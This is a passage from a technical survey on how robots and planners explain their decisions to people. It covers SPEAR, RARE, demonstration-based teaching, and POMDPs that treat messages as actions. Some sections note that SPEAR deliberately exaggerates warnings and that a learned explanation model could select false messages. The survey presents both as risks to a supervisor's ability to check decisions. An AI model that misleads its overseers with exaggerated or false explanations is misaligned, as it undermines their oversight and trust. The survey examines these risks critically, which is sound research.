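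The system also shouldn't present these numbers as probabilities, because they are discounted feature expectations. A target found after eight moves, for example, counts as 0.66 of a success. The published figures fit a grid of 25 cells, of which the person's route crosses nine, so the route has a 36% chance of finding the target, not the discounted 29.6%. The robot's chance must be at least 73%, or at least twice the person's. This agrees with the "about twice as often" in the explanation that Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg suggest, whereas dividing one feature expectation by the other would have given 2.5.

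#### A fixed path against a policy that reacts

The comparison treats the person's route as a fixed list of moves, which the robot would follow even if its sensor had just detected the target in the next cell. The robot's own policy can respond to every reading. A person who draws a route on a map probably expects the robot to turn aside if it finds something. On a grid of 25 cells, the person's route crosses nine cells and passes within one cell of another seven. With reliable readings, a robot that turned aside whenever it detected the target could find it in 64% of cases instead of 36%. Noisy readings would lower that figure, and continuing the search with the remaining battery would raise it. Part of the gap between 366 and 150 therefore comes from a restriction that the person may never have intended. Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg call the fixed path a substantial assumption and suggest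 that future methods should account for how observations change people's plans.

The 2023 method has the opposite bias. It estimates the value of the supervisor's dispatch as if the planner would make every later decision, so the estimate reflects the planner's foresight rather than the supervisor's. A compromise would be to follow the person's plan for a few steps and then let the planner continue. The person could choose the number of steps.

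#### When the difference in outcomes is not the reason

In the second case study, the target is worth 100 and there are three locations of interest. The person asks why the robot didn't visit the most valuable of these, in the far corner. The battery lasts only 12 moves, so the robot could not get there and back. Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg therefore cut the person's path short and compare the shortened path with the robot's policy. The values in the last row are the feature expectations multiplied by the rewards.

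| Feature | Reward | Robot's policy | Person's shortened path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location in the far corner | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second location | 1 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Third location | 1 | 0.354 | 0.684 |
| Target | 100 | 0.550 | 0.241 |
| Battery limit reached | 0 | 0.346 | 0.559 |
| Value | – | 55.6 | 24.8 |

These numbers show that the robot's policy is better, but the person asked about the far corner, where both plans have a 0. The battery makes that trip impossible. Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg add this reason to their suggested explanation from their own knowledge of the task, since the feature expectations do not show it. They wrote the explanations for both case studies themselves and left translating numbers into sentences automatically to future work.

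A dispatcher could use the same kind of contrast. In the earlier invented example, it would tell the supervisor that sending both people to location 1 leads to expected penalties of 50 there and 150 at location 2, while the supervisor's dispatch leads to 110 at each. The planner would not have to estimate the supervisor's weights. The message might also uncover a mistaken belief. A supervisor who thinks that repairperson 2 never fails would find 110 at location 1 surprisingly high and could ask about it.

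### Describing a region in words

Sometimes the person has sensible priorities but doesn't know where the danger is. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021), in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, consider a person trying to leave a burning building without knowing where the fires are. A list of burning grid cells would not help. Their algorithm, SPEAR, looks for a short warning that will lead the person to a safe route. The planner can see the whole building, so its task is an MDP. SPEAR works in four steps:

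1. It estimates the person's reward function from their movements, building on an earlier method by Tabrez and colleagues that infers which rewards a person doesn't know about.
2. It simulates where the person would go and records the states in which the total reward falls below a threshold, such as burning cells on the way to an exit.
3. It chooses phrases that cover all these states.
4. It tells the person that the places described carry a bad reward.

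Each phrase comes with a *predicate*, a test of whether the phrase applies to a given state. Choosing the phrases is a *set cover* problem, in which the aim is to cover every item on a list as cheaply as possible. Tabrez and colleagues write it as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Here xⱼ is 1 if the warning includes phrase j and 0 if it doesn't:

minimise Σ cⱼ xⱼ + L Σ Σ vₖⱼ xⱼ

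subject to Σ uᵢⱼ xⱼ ≥ 1 for every state i that needs a warning

The cost cⱼ can be the length of phrase j. The number uᵢⱼ is 1 if phrase j covers dangerous state i, so the constraint requires at least one phrase to cover each of these states. The number vₖⱼ is 1 if phrase j covers the k-th state on the route the person should take, and L is a large penalty for warning the person away from that route.

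Suppose two cells in the central hallway are burning, and each word in a phrase adds 1 to its score. "The building is on fire" covers both cells, but it also covers all ten states on the safe route. With L = 100, its score is 5 + 10 × 100 = 1,005. "The center hallway is on fire" scores 6 because it doesn't cover the safe route, so SPEAR would choose it.

If the best available phrases still overlap the safe route, SPEAR penalises the overlapping states, plans another route and tries again. It stops when it finds a route that its phrases don't overlap, or when no combination of phrases covers the dangers.

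#### Deliberate imprecision

SPEAR accepts exaggerated statements if they lead to the right route. Tabrez and colleagues give the example "The center hallway is on fire", said when only part of the hallway is burning. Allowing exaggeration lets SPEAR work with a limited vocabulary and suit the warning to the listener. A visitor who doesn't know where Conference Room 3 is may not be able to use a warning about a fire near it, but could act on a warning that the north half of the building is on fire.

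Model reconciliation as Chakraborti and colleagues defined it would rule out exaggeration, because every correction to the person's model has to agree with the robot's. An exaggeration can also stop working when the person learns more. Someone who looks into the hallway and sees no flames at the near end may decide the warning was wrong and walk towards the fire.

People may distrust such statements anyway. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues tested a robot that could either tell its human partner what to do or explain its own behaviour. Many participants questioned whether the explanations were true. Commands coordinated the team most effectively, and the robot kept its partner's trust when it used them. The experiments did not test exaggeration, but they suggest that a robot cannot count on people accepting its reasons.

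SPEAR is designed to make the listener act well, which seems a good enough reason to exaggerate during a fire. But a dispatch supervisor has to check the planner's decisions. If the explanation were that every fault at location 1 is urgent, the supervisor might approve a decision without properly checking it.

#### Speed and evidence

SPEAR could choose from nearly 10,000 phrases within 50 seconds. An earlier method by Hayes and Shah took 60 to 120 seconds to choose from ten on similar hardware. The earlier method's computing time grows exponentially with the number of phrases, while SPEAR's grew linearly, although SPEAR took longer when it had to try several routes. SPEAR can join basic phrases with "and", so 13 basic phrases give 8,191 combinations.

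Hayes and Shah's method finds an exact description and checks the phrases against the states as it runs, while SPEAR accepts an approximate description and checks the phrases beforehand. The repair problem has far too many states for a dispatcher to check phrases against all of them in advance, so it would have to use a sample of likely states and risk missing a rare one.

Tabrez and colleagues tested SPEAR in simulated evacuations on a grid of 625 cells. The reward was 100 for reaching an exit, −100 for entering a fire and −1 for each step. They report that the simulated person's total reward rose substantially after the warning, even when each step had a 15% chance of going in the wrong direction. In another demonstration, one robot told a second that throwing away an energy drink carried a bad reward, and the second changed its plan. The simulated person and the second robot understood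 every phrase and replanned perfectly. The tests show that SPEAR finds suitable phrases quickly, but because no people took part, they don't show that people would respond to those phrases as intended.

### Teaching with demonstrations

A planner can also show what it does and let the person work out its priorities. This reverses the roles in the 2023 method, because the person infers reward weights from the planner's actions. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this with a simulated self-driving car in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*. Its reward function weighed distance from another car against features such as acceleration, turning and progress towards its goal. They wanted to help future passengers anticipate how the car would drive.

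Most driving reveals little about these weights, because on an empty road a cautious car and an aggressive one behave alike. Huang and colleagues therefore had the computer select examples by simulating a learner who updates a probability for each possible set of weights:

P(φ | examples) ∝ P(φ) Π P(exampleᵢ | φ)

The product runs over the examples shown so far. The computer chooses examples from 21,216 possible driving situations, each time adding the one that most increases the simulated learner's probability for the car's true weights. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no further example would increase that probability.

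The selection depends on what the simulated learner can notice. An exact learner rejects any weights under which the car's path would not have been the best. A single example taught this learner the correct weights, but real people cannot tell the best path from one that is almost as good. Huang and colleagues also tried five approximate learners, one of which keeps any weights whose best path stays, on average, within a set distance of the path shown.

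Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. After watching one set of examples, participants saw six new situations and chose which of four paths the car would take. Their score was their confidence on a scale from 1 to 7, made negative if they were wrong. People who saw the examples chosen for the distance-based learner scored higher than those who saw the exact learner's single example (p = 0.025). However, Huang and colleagues chose this learner because it had performed best of the five, which makes the result look stronger than it is. In a follow-up, its examples did not significantly outperform a set of eight random situations (p = 0.23).

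The reason seems to be that people generalised too readily. Those who had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one expected it always to merge in front, and did worse on merging behind than people who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues then added a rule that the examples had to cover every type of manoeuvre, and tested it on another 63 recruits, of whom they kept 53. Examples chosen with both the rule and the learner model outperformed the random set (p = 0.049), while random examples that followed the rule did not (p = 0.159). The first result is only just significant, and they acknowledge that they did not correct it for the number of comparisons.

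A dispatcher could cause the same misunderstanding by showing only cases where it sends both people to location 1. It should also show a case where it splits them up, such as the one with two urgent mechanical faults.

#### Choosing examples that contradict expectations

Lee and colleagues choose each demonstration based on what the person probably expects by that point. One of their robots delivers a package, and its reward function includes −1 for each step and −3 for mud. The robot first takes two extra steps to avoid mud, from which the person can infer that mud is at least as bad as two steps. The person may now expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour. In the next demonstration, a detour would take four extra steps, so the robot drives through the mud, and the person can infer that mud is no worse than four steps.

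Each demonstration puts a constraint on the robot's weights:

φ · (μ_robot − μ_expected) ≥ 0

The two feature expectations come from the path the robot took and the path the person expected. Standard inverse reinforcement learning compares the robot's path with alternatives that differ from it by a single action. Some of these make no sense to a person, such as a path that starts a detour and then turns back into the mud. Lee and colleagues instead sample weights the person might still believe, work out the path each would lead to, and select the demonstration that rules out the largest share of the remaining possibilities.

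They tested this on 216 people, four of whom they excluded, using three simple grid games. Participants knew which features mattered but not their weights. They watched five or seven demonstrations in each game and then predicted the robot's path in six new layouts. With the new method, participants correctly predicted 44% of the hardest paths, compared with 37% when the demonstrations were chosen against one-action alternatives. On the easiest layouts they did worse, at 83% compared with 90%. The overall difference was not significant, and participants reported that the new demonstrations took more mental effort. Introducing the features gradually made no significant difference either.

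A surprising example is more informative, but only to someone who can follow it. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) suggest in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* that the earlier lessons moved too quickly past the basic ideas. Their later system tests people during the lesson. It represents the learner's possible beliefs about the weights with a set of particles, much as POMCP represents the hidden state, and updates the particles after every demonstration and answer. If someone makes a mistake, the system shows the correct path, gives another demonstration of the point they missed and tests them again.

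Lee and colleagues analysed 204 of the study's 206 participants, in three equal groups. They used two grid games to measure *regret*, the reward lost by following the participant's predicted path instead of the best one.

| Teaching method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| Demonstrations, tests, corrections and extra help after mistakes | 0.24 |

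The full system reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the improvement came from the harder game, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. Longer lessons alone do not explain the improvement, since the median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group.

The groups did not differ significantly in how well participants thought they understood the robot. This matters for the 2023 method because it would ask the supervisor whether an explanation was useful. Asking the supervisor to predict the planner's next dispatch might be a better check.

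Narayan showed people incorrect robot behaviour, which they had to explain and correct. The experiment had 39 participants in three groups, and 30 of them returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure, but with only 12 to 14 people in each, the experiment could have detected only large effects. Those who had explained their reasoning improved slightly between the two tests, which Narayan takes as a sign of better retention, but this difference was not significant either.

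The written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people assigned to write them, 15 mostly discussed features, costs and trade-offs, and only two mostly copied what they had seen before. This supports the assumption that people infer a reward function from behaviour, but the demonstrations were designed to reveal trade-offs, which may have encouraged them to think that way.

#### Demonstrations when the state is hidden

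In all these studies, people could see the features that influenced the robot or car, such as mud or another vehicle. A dispatch demonstration would be harder to interpret, since the planner might send both repairpeople to location 1 because the penalty there is high or because the readings make a fault there more likely. The planner would have to show its belief alongside each action, and the supervisor would have to understand both.

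Demonstrations also take time. The two games in Lee and colleagues' 2024 study required medians of 11 and 22 demonstrations and tests. That could be reasonable for training a new supervisor, but it is too much for someone approving a single dispatch.

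## Planning explanations when the person's beliefs are hidden

After choosing a message, a planner still has to decide whether to send it, because the message takes up the person's time and may tell them something they already know. The planner cannot observe what the person knows, so several research groups have included that knowledge in the hidden state of a POMDP and added messages to its actions.

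### Speaking as an action

Suppose the supervisor may or may not know that the penalty for a late repair is twice as large at location 1 as elsewhere. The state needs one more true/false variable, which is true if the supervisor knows this. The planner can still choose any of the 16 dispatches, or it can tell the supervisor the penalties. Telling the supervisor repairs nothing and takes some of their time, but it can change the variable from false to true. The supervisor's approvals and objections become observations, alongside the fault readings.

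An invented example shows how the planner learns from these replies. The planner starts with a 20% chance that the supervisor doesn't know about the higher penalty, and it proposes sending both repairpeople to location 1. The supervisor would object 10% of the time if they knew about the penalty and 60% if they didn't. By Bayes' rule, an objection raises the chance that they don't know from 20% to 60%. An approval instead lowers it from 20% to 10%, and a second lowers it to 4.7%.

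If the robot's actions include messages, tree search can compare the value of sending one with the value of each dispatch. A message lowers the immediate reward, but it may raise later rewards if it helps the supervisor make better decisions. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) applies the same reasoning to questions. An explanation corrects the person's beliefs about the state or the robot's actions, while a question corrects the robot's beliefs about the person's costs and values. The robot uses both to get the best result for the person.

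The additions make planning harder. There are now 17 actions, and each of the 64 status reports can come with an approval or an objection. At depth three, the repair problem's search tree therefore grows from about one billion nodes to about ten billion.

### RARE: finding the reward that the person has missed

Tabrez and colleagues built a POMDP of this kind in 2019 for a robot and a person working on the same task. They called it RARE (Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation). It assumes that the robot has the true reward function and that the person plans well but doesn't know about some of the rewards.

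The hidden state includes a *comprehension feature* for each part of the reward function, which records whether the person knows about that part. In the paper's small example, a grid has a reward of 10 in the top left corner and 100 in the top right. Someone who heads for the top left probably doesn't know about the reward of 100.

RARE considers only people whose reward weight for each item is either the robot's own or zero. It could represent a supervisor who has never heard of the penalty at location 1, but not one who gives it 70% of the planner's weight. Tabrez and colleagues also point out that it cannot represent somebody who imagines a reward that doesn't exist.

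To estimate what the person knows, the robot compares their moves with what people with different knowledge would do:

1. For each combination of known rewards, it computes the best policy for somebody who knows only those rewards.
2. It turns each policy into a *hidden Markov model*, which gives the probability of any sequence of moves by a person following that policy.
3. It calculates the probability of the person's actual moves under each model.
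4. It gives the POMDP the best-fitting model as an observation, and the POMDP updates its belief about the comprehension features.

#### A problem in the observation formula

The POMDP needs to know how likely each observation is in each state. Tabrez and colleagues propose this formula:

P(oᵢ | s) = exp( P(moves | oᵢ) ) / Σ exp( P(moves | oⱼ) )

Here oᵢ is the observation that model i fits best, P(moves | oᵢ) is the probability of the person's moves under that model, and the sum runs over all the models. The formula is meant to favour models that fit well, but it hardly separates good fits from poor ones. If one model gives the moves a probability of 0.01 and another gives them 0.0001, the first fits a hundred times better, yet the formula assigns them 50.2% and 49.8%. Using the logarithms of the probabilities would give 99% and 1%.

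Even if the moves were certain under one model and impossible under the other, the printed formula would give the two models probabilities of only 73% and 27%. Watching the person for longer moves the results closer to an even split, because every uncertain move lowers the probability of the whole sequence.

The right-hand side also doesn't contain the state s, so each observation is equally likely in every state. Such observations cannot change a belief, so a robot that used the formula as printed would learn nothing about the person. Tabrez and colleagues write that the observation should tend to match the comprehension features in the state, so the printed version probably leaves something out. The robot could instead use Bayes' rule directly, multiplying its prior probability for each combination of known rewards by the probability of the moves under that combination's model.

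#### How fast the candidates multiply

Each additional part of the reward function doubles the number of combinations. Tabrez and colleagues tested RARE on a colour-based version of Sudoku whose reward function had three parts (a rule about rows, a rule about neighbouring blocks and a reward for finishing), which gives 2³ = 8 candidate reward functions. With 20 parts there would be 1,048,576, each requiring its own policy and hidden Markov model. Comprehension features also multiply the number of states. Adding one for each of the repair problem's five reward features would increase it from 137 billion to 4.4 trillion.

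Tabrez and colleagues suggest merging similar states, making assumptions about what the person knows, or considering only some of the candidates. If the robot assumed that the person was missing at most one of 20 parts, it would have only 21 candidates, but it would misdiagnose anyone missing more than one.

Another option is the particle filter that Lee and colleagues used for teaching with demonstrations, which lets the designer choose the number of particles instead of doubling it for every new feature. Particles can also represent a weight of 70%. However, a fixed number of particles covers the possible combinations of weights more thinly as the number of weights grows.

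#### Choosing the correction

Once RARE has estimated what the person knows, it looks for the missing part of their reward model that would be most useful to explain. It first simulates what the person will do with their current knowledge and adds up the true rewards, including those the person doesn't know about. It then repeats the simulation once for each missing part, assuming the person also knows that part. RARE puts the part that leads to the highest total into a sentence template, which warns the person that their next move will lead to failure and identifies where the failure will happen and which rule is responsible.

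The printed pseudocode has an assignment reversed. Suppose the person's current plan scores −100, learning rule A would raise this to 80, and learning rule B would raise it to 20. After testing A, the algorithm should store 80 as the score to beat, but as printed it keeps −100. If the algorithm tests B next, B also beats −100 and replaces A, so the robot explains the less useful rule. Swapping the two sides of the assignment fixes this.

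Testing one addition at a time can also miss corrections that help only in combination. For example, a trip might reduce total reward by 12 but pass two rewards of 10 each, neither of which the person knows about. Learning of both would lead the person to make the trip and gain 8, but someone who learned of only one would still stay at home, so neither addition improves the result on its own and the robot has no reason to mention either.

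RARE chooses corrections by their consequences, whereas the 2023 method of Kraske, Saksena and colleagues chooses the smallest change in weights that could explain a disagreement. If a supervisor had overlooked the penalties at two locations, RARE would correct the one that mattered more for the coming decisions. That seems more useful to someone about to approve a dispatch, but it is possible only because RARE assumes that the robot's rewards are correct.

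### When interrupting pays

A RARE robot should explain something when the benefit of the correction outweighs the consequences of staying silent. For a single decision, four quantities determine whether it does:

- p is the chance that the person has the misunderstanding.
- u is the chance of uptake, meaning that a person with the misunderstanding takes in the message and acts on it.
- L is the loss that a successful correction avoids.
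- c is the cost of speaking.

If the robot stays silent, the expected loss is pL. If it speaks, it pays c and still suffers the loss when the message fails, so the expected loss is c + p(1 − u)L. Speaking is better when

p · u · L > c

With u = 0.8, L = 50 and c = 2, the robot should speak if p is above 2 / (0.8 × 50) = 5%. In the earlier example, the dispatcher should therefore still state the penalties after one approval, when the chance of a misunderstanding is 10%, but not after two, when it is 4.7%. If the loss were 10, the threshold would be 25%, and if it were 2.5 or less, the robot should never speak.

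In RARE's POMDP, an explanation changes the comprehension feature directly, which amounts to assuming that u = 1. The threshold in the example would then be 4%. The assumption is optimistic, since one participant in the RARE study reported missing the robot's warning.

The loss L should also include the effect on later decisions. A misunderstanding that causes a loss of 5 per dispatch and would affect ten dispatches has an L of 50. The simple rule also leaves out the option of waiting. If the supervisor's next reply will probably reveal what they know, and nothing irreversible will happen before then, it may be better to wait even when p is above the threshold. A POMDP planner accounts for both later losses and the option of waiting if it searches far enough ahead.

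The threshold depends on how the designer counts the cost of an interruption. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) gives it as

threshold = c_intrude / (r_hit + c_miss + c_intrude)

where c_intrude is the cost of intruding on somebody, r_hit the reward for a justified action and c_miss the cost of failing to act. This follows if intruding costs something only when it wasn't needed. With c_intrude = 2 and the other two terms adding up to 40, the threshold is 4.8%, almost the same as before. The formula appears in a list of what the paper's system would need to be a sound POMDP. The system itself judges each video clip separately, without carrying a belief from one clip to the next.

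Robots can apply the same comparison to asking for help. In their paper on SPEAR, Tabrez and colleagues describe earlier work by Kaupp and others, in which robots query a human operator only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) works through a case in which a robot has failed at a task and has a diagnosis that is correct with probability p. The right repair costs 1. A wrong one costs 10, after which the robot still has to make the right repair. Asking a person costs 3, and the answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. The expected costs are:

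repair now: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

ask first: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The two are equal at p = 0.59, so the robot should ask when it is less confident than this. If the penalty for a question were 6, the robot should ask only when p is below 0.24, and if it were 10, the robot should never ask.

The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) instead stays silent about a person's false belief until the belief blocks what the person is trying to do. When a man cannot find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. Waiting avoids needless interruptions and does little harm when mistakes are easy to undo. In the Sudoku game, players could not move a block once they had placed it, so the RARE robot spoke after the person had picked a colour but before they placed the block. A dispatcher should also speak early, because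 a repairperson sent to the wrong location may not be available again before a penalty falls due.

### Learning which steps puzzle people

RARE has to compute what a person would do under each possible set of rewards. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan and colleagues instead learn directly from people which steps look strange and which messages make those steps look sensible. They prepare a list of messages about the robot's task, show people what the robot does, and ask them to label each step as explicable or inexplicable after hearing some of the messages. A *labelling model* then predicts the labels for other combinations of steps and messages.

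To explain a sequence of steps, the robot chooses the set of messages M that minimises

C(M) + α Σ (1 − ℒ(step, M))

where C(M) is the cost of the messages, ℒ is the predicted label (1 for explicable, 0 for inexplicable), the sum runs over the steps, and α sets how much an inexplicable step matters. Suppose that three steps look strange and α is 2, so saying nothing scores 6. Message A costs 1 and leaves one strange step, for a score of 3. Adding message B, which costs 3, would clear up the last step but raise the score to 4. The robot would therefore give message A and leave one step unexplained.

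Sreedharan and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated people in three small grid tasks. They created each simulated person's model by changing three randomly chosen facts about a task, then used that model to generate the labels. A decision tree, which predicts a label by applying a series of simple tests to the step and the messages, learned these labels well.

Sreedharan and colleagues then recruited 45 people online to watch the warehouse robot, which had a full battery but still had to take a fragile box to the docking station for inspection. Each person labelled eight sequences and, after the first, received one of seven messages, in random order. The researchers excluded seven people who found nothing strange in the first sequence and trained a decision tree on the other 38 people's labels. In ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the data and tests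 on the rest, the tree's average score was 0.935.

The tree also predicted that the message "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station #1" would be enough to make the detour explicable, because people could infer that the box must be fragile. The formal definition of a minimally complete explanation would require the robot to state both facts, so a learned model can find shorter explanations than the definition allows.

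The score of 0.935 is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps people found inexplicable. If 90% of the labels had been "explicable", a model that always predicted this would have scored 0.9. All the participants had read the same instructions, because Sreedharan and colleagues wanted to test whether people with similar knowledge would give similar labels, so the score is not evidence that the model would work for people whose knowledge differs. The study also didn't test whether explanations chosen by the model help anybody.

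The robot doesn't need a model of what the person believes, but the disadvantage is that the method doesn't require its messages to be true, as Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge. If a false message removed more confusion at a lower cost, the formula would select it, so the designer has to check that every message on the list is true.

### Planning for several types of user

Sreedharan and colleagues suggested handling a mixed group by training one labelling model for each type of user and using a POMDP to work out which type the robot was dealing with. Soni and colleagues built this system in 2021. Their main example is a robot that takes a disaster victim to a shelter while a supervisor evaluates its actions. The supervisor can be any of five types, each wrong about two facts. One type, for instance, thinks that refuelling is unnecessary and that the robot could break down in a puddle.

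#### Finding the types

The robot learns the types from labels it collects from several observers. It trains a labelling model for each observer, then finds the smallest set of messages that would make every step that observer labelled look explicable. Observers who need similar messages go into the same cluster.

Soni and colleagues choose the number of clusters by counting *disagreements*. A disagreement occurs when two observers in the same cluster have received the same messages but label the same step differently. The count falls as the number of clusters rises and levels off once each cluster contains only one type, so the system looks for the point where the curve bends.

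With three simulated observers per type, the method found the correct types in the disaster task and in two of three versions of a second task, Four Rooms. In the other version, which had four types, it merged two types whose observers had found every step explicable. This seems harmless as long as the robot's later behaviour resembles what those observers saw, since neither type needed an explanation.

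#### The POMDP

The state contains the part of the robot's behaviour the person has seen, the labels they have given, the messages they have received, the messages queued for sending, and the person's type. Only the type is hidden. The robot can add a message to the queue or take the *explain* action, which sends the queued messages and shows the person one more step. The person then labels every step so far, and these labels are the observations.

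Each message carries a communication penalty, multiplied by a factor λ. Each step labelled inexplicable also carries a penalty, which applies again every time the person sees the step and still finds it strange. If the first of ten steps is never explained, its total penalty is ten times that of an unexplained final step. The repeated penalty encourages the robot to clear up early confusion quickly, while discounting encourages it to delay messages until they are needed.

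After each round, the robot updates its belief about the type t:

b′(t) ∝ b(t) Π P(labelᵢ | stepᵢ, messages, t)

The product runs over all the steps shown so far. Suppose the five types are equally likely, and the robot picks up a first-aid kit without explaining why. Only type B considers this a mistake. If the labelling models are right 98% of the time, the label "inexplicable" raises the probability of type B from 20% to 92%, so acting without an explanation has shown the robot which explanations the person is likely to need.

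Multiplying over all the steps in every round counts some evidence more than once. In the study with people, the screen kept each person's earlier labels unless they changed them. If the first-aid label carried over to the next round with no new relevant message, the formula would still raise the probability of type B to 99.8%. A single careless click could therefore make the robot almost certain of the wrong type. Counting only new or changed labels would be safer.

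#### Comparing the solvers

Solving this POMDP exactly would take too long, so Soni and colleagues compare three approximations. *QMDP* computes the best action values for each type as if the type were known, then averages them using the current belief:

Q(b, a) ≈ Σ b(t) Q_t(s, a)

QMDP in effect assumes that the robot will know the person's type after the next step, so a robot using it never gives up reward to learn the type. QHR is faster and assumes that the robot can give no explanations after the current one. The third solver, POMCP, searches two steps ahead and uses QMDP to estimate what follows.

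The next table shows the cost of an "oracle" that knows the person's type, and how far each method's cost exceeds the oracle's. The last column is for a robot that uses one labelling model for everyone.

| Task | λ | Oracle's cost | QMDP | POMCP | QHR | One model for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 7.11 |
| Four Rooms | 2.5 | 1.31 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 2.03 | 8.14 |
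| Disaster rescue | 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.06 | 2.00 | 3.46 | 11.93 |
| Disaster rescue | 1.0 | 1.73 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 5.86 | 12.06 |
| Disaster rescue | 2.5 | 4.33 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 5.36 | 11.73 |

Distinguishing between types made by far the largest difference. In the disaster task with λ = 1, QMDP had a total cost of 2.7, compared with 13.8 for the robot that treated everybody alike. QMDP's total cost was still 54% higher than the oracle's. Each figure for this task is an average of only 15 runs, three for each type, so small differences between QMDP and POMCP mean little.

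Looking ahead brought little benefit because the person labels every step anyway. If the robot guesses the wrong type, the next unexpected label corrects the guess. QMDP would do worse if gathering information carried a penalty, for example if the robot had to interrupt the supervisor with a question, because it assigns no value to asking.

The simulated users each belonged to one of the types that had supplied the training data, and followed their type's model exactly. Real people may not fit any type. For example, someone confused by both first-aid kits and puddles would match none of them. The five types involve ten false beliefs, which could combine in 1,024 ways, and the system avoids RARE's very large number of candidates by assuming that only a few combinations occur. Soni and colleagues also tested personalised explanations on 40 people, but they assigned each participant a type and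 told them what that type believes, so this study didn't test that assumption either.

### When partners misjudge each other's abilities

Hidden beliefs can concern a partner's abilities as well as rewards. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee and colleagues describe a robot that shops with a person. Neither partner knows at first which items the other can pick up. The robot has to work out the person's list, the person's chance of success with each type of item, and the person's estimate of the robot's chances, which are all part of the hidden state.

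A robot can misread a person's goals if it ignores what the person is able to do. Suppose there is an even chance that the list includes a cleaning product, and a capable person who needed it would pick it up at each turn with probability 0.5. If the person leaves it on the shelf for three turns, the robot lowers its estimate that the product is on the list to 11%. But if the person cannot pick up this product, leaving it there is not evidence about the list, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

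The robot stores each estimate of ability as a count of successes and failures. Nine successes and one failure represent an estimated 90% chance of success, and five more failures would lower this to 9/15, or 60%. The robot models the person's opinion of it in the same way, assuming that the person updates this opinion after seeing the robot succeed or fail.

The robot can also communicate by acting out a failure. For instance, it can hover over a bag of sweets to show that it cannot pick it up. To encourage this, Lee and colleagues add a *calibration reward*, which measures how closely the person's estimate of the robot matches the truth:

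calibration = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

Here p gives the person's estimated probabilities of success and failure, and q gives the true ones. If the person thinks the robot has a 90% chance of picking up the sweets and the true chance is zero, the overlap is 0.1. Five demonstrations of failure would raise it to 0.4. The robot therefore has a reason to teach the person even if this doesn't help with the current list, because the knowledge carries over to later rounds.

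The paper's variant of POMCP is called TICC-MCP. Each simulation samples a shopping list and estimates of ability from the robot's belief. The robot chooses an action, the simulated person chooses one that suits the list, and the simulator determines whether each action succeeds. It then updates the success counts and continues to the next turn. The simulated person doesn't reason about the robot's plans, so the search avoids an endless chain of each partner predicting the other.

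Lee and colleagues compared TICC-MCP with a version of POMCP that inferred the shopping list but had neither the ability estimates nor the calibration reward. In simulations with up to five item types and ten lists, TICC-MCP consistently earned higher average rewards after five rounds of practice.

They also ran an experiment with a real robot and 28 people, and analysed the data from 24 of them. The person could not pick up the cleaning product and the robot could not pick up the sweets, so they needed each other to finish. Over the last three of five rounds, pairs with the TICC-MCP robot earned significantly higher rewards (p = 0.002). Participants also reported more trust in that robot at the end (p = 0.037), but this was one of four survey questions and would not remain significant after the correction for multiple tests that Lee and colleagues applied to the rewards. The comparison robot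 neither estimated the person's ability nor taught them about its own, so the experiment cannot show which of these made the difference.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

A person can also be wrong about what the robot has understood. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) study a learner that a person teaches to sort cards by a rule it doesn't know, such as red cards in one bin and blue cards in the other. People tend to keep giving examples of the rule and forget to rule out alternatives, such as sorting by shape. They may then think the learner has understood when it hasn't.

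The learner uses an *interactive POMDP*, whose hidden state includes a model of the other agent's beliefs. It keeps several models of the teacher, with different biases, and gives more probability to those that predict the teacher's actions. By default, it states how sure it is about some part of the rule. If it detects that the difference between what it knows and what the teacher thinks it knows is above a threshold, which Callaghan and colleagues chose by experiment, it adds a statement about what the teacher seems to be trying to convey and which alternative is still possible. The learner uses the interactive POMDP only to track beliefs, since solving it would take a lot of computation, and it doesn't search through future conversations to decide whether to add a statement.

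A dispatcher could face the same problem if the supervisor assumes the planner already knows about repairperson 2's overtime and so never mentions it.

*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) also uses an estimate of what the person thinks of the robot. The robot chooses statements about its plan by how informative they would be to someone with that view, instead of only checking that they are consistent with its own model.

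In *Learning Human Perception Dynamics for Informative Robot Communication*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) include communication among the actions in the search tree. Their simulated robot explores a maze while a remote operator suggests routes from an outdated map. At each step, the robot can move or send a picture taken from one of eight angles. A neural network trained on data from more than 50 people predicts which walls the operator will add to the map or remove after seeing the picture. The search rewards each picture by the expected number of changes, so a picture earns 2.4 if the operator has a 0.8 probability of changing each of three squares.

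This reward counts every change, including mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the network correctly predicts that the operator will draw a wall in the wrong place, and the formula would reward the robot for that error. The calibration reward in TICC-MCP avoids this by comparing the person's estimate with the truth. Chen and colleagues also give the search the operator's current map, so the planner is uncertain about how the operator will react but not about what they believe at the start. In a study with ten people, their robot sent far less data than one that streamed video continuously, but task performance did not differ significantly.

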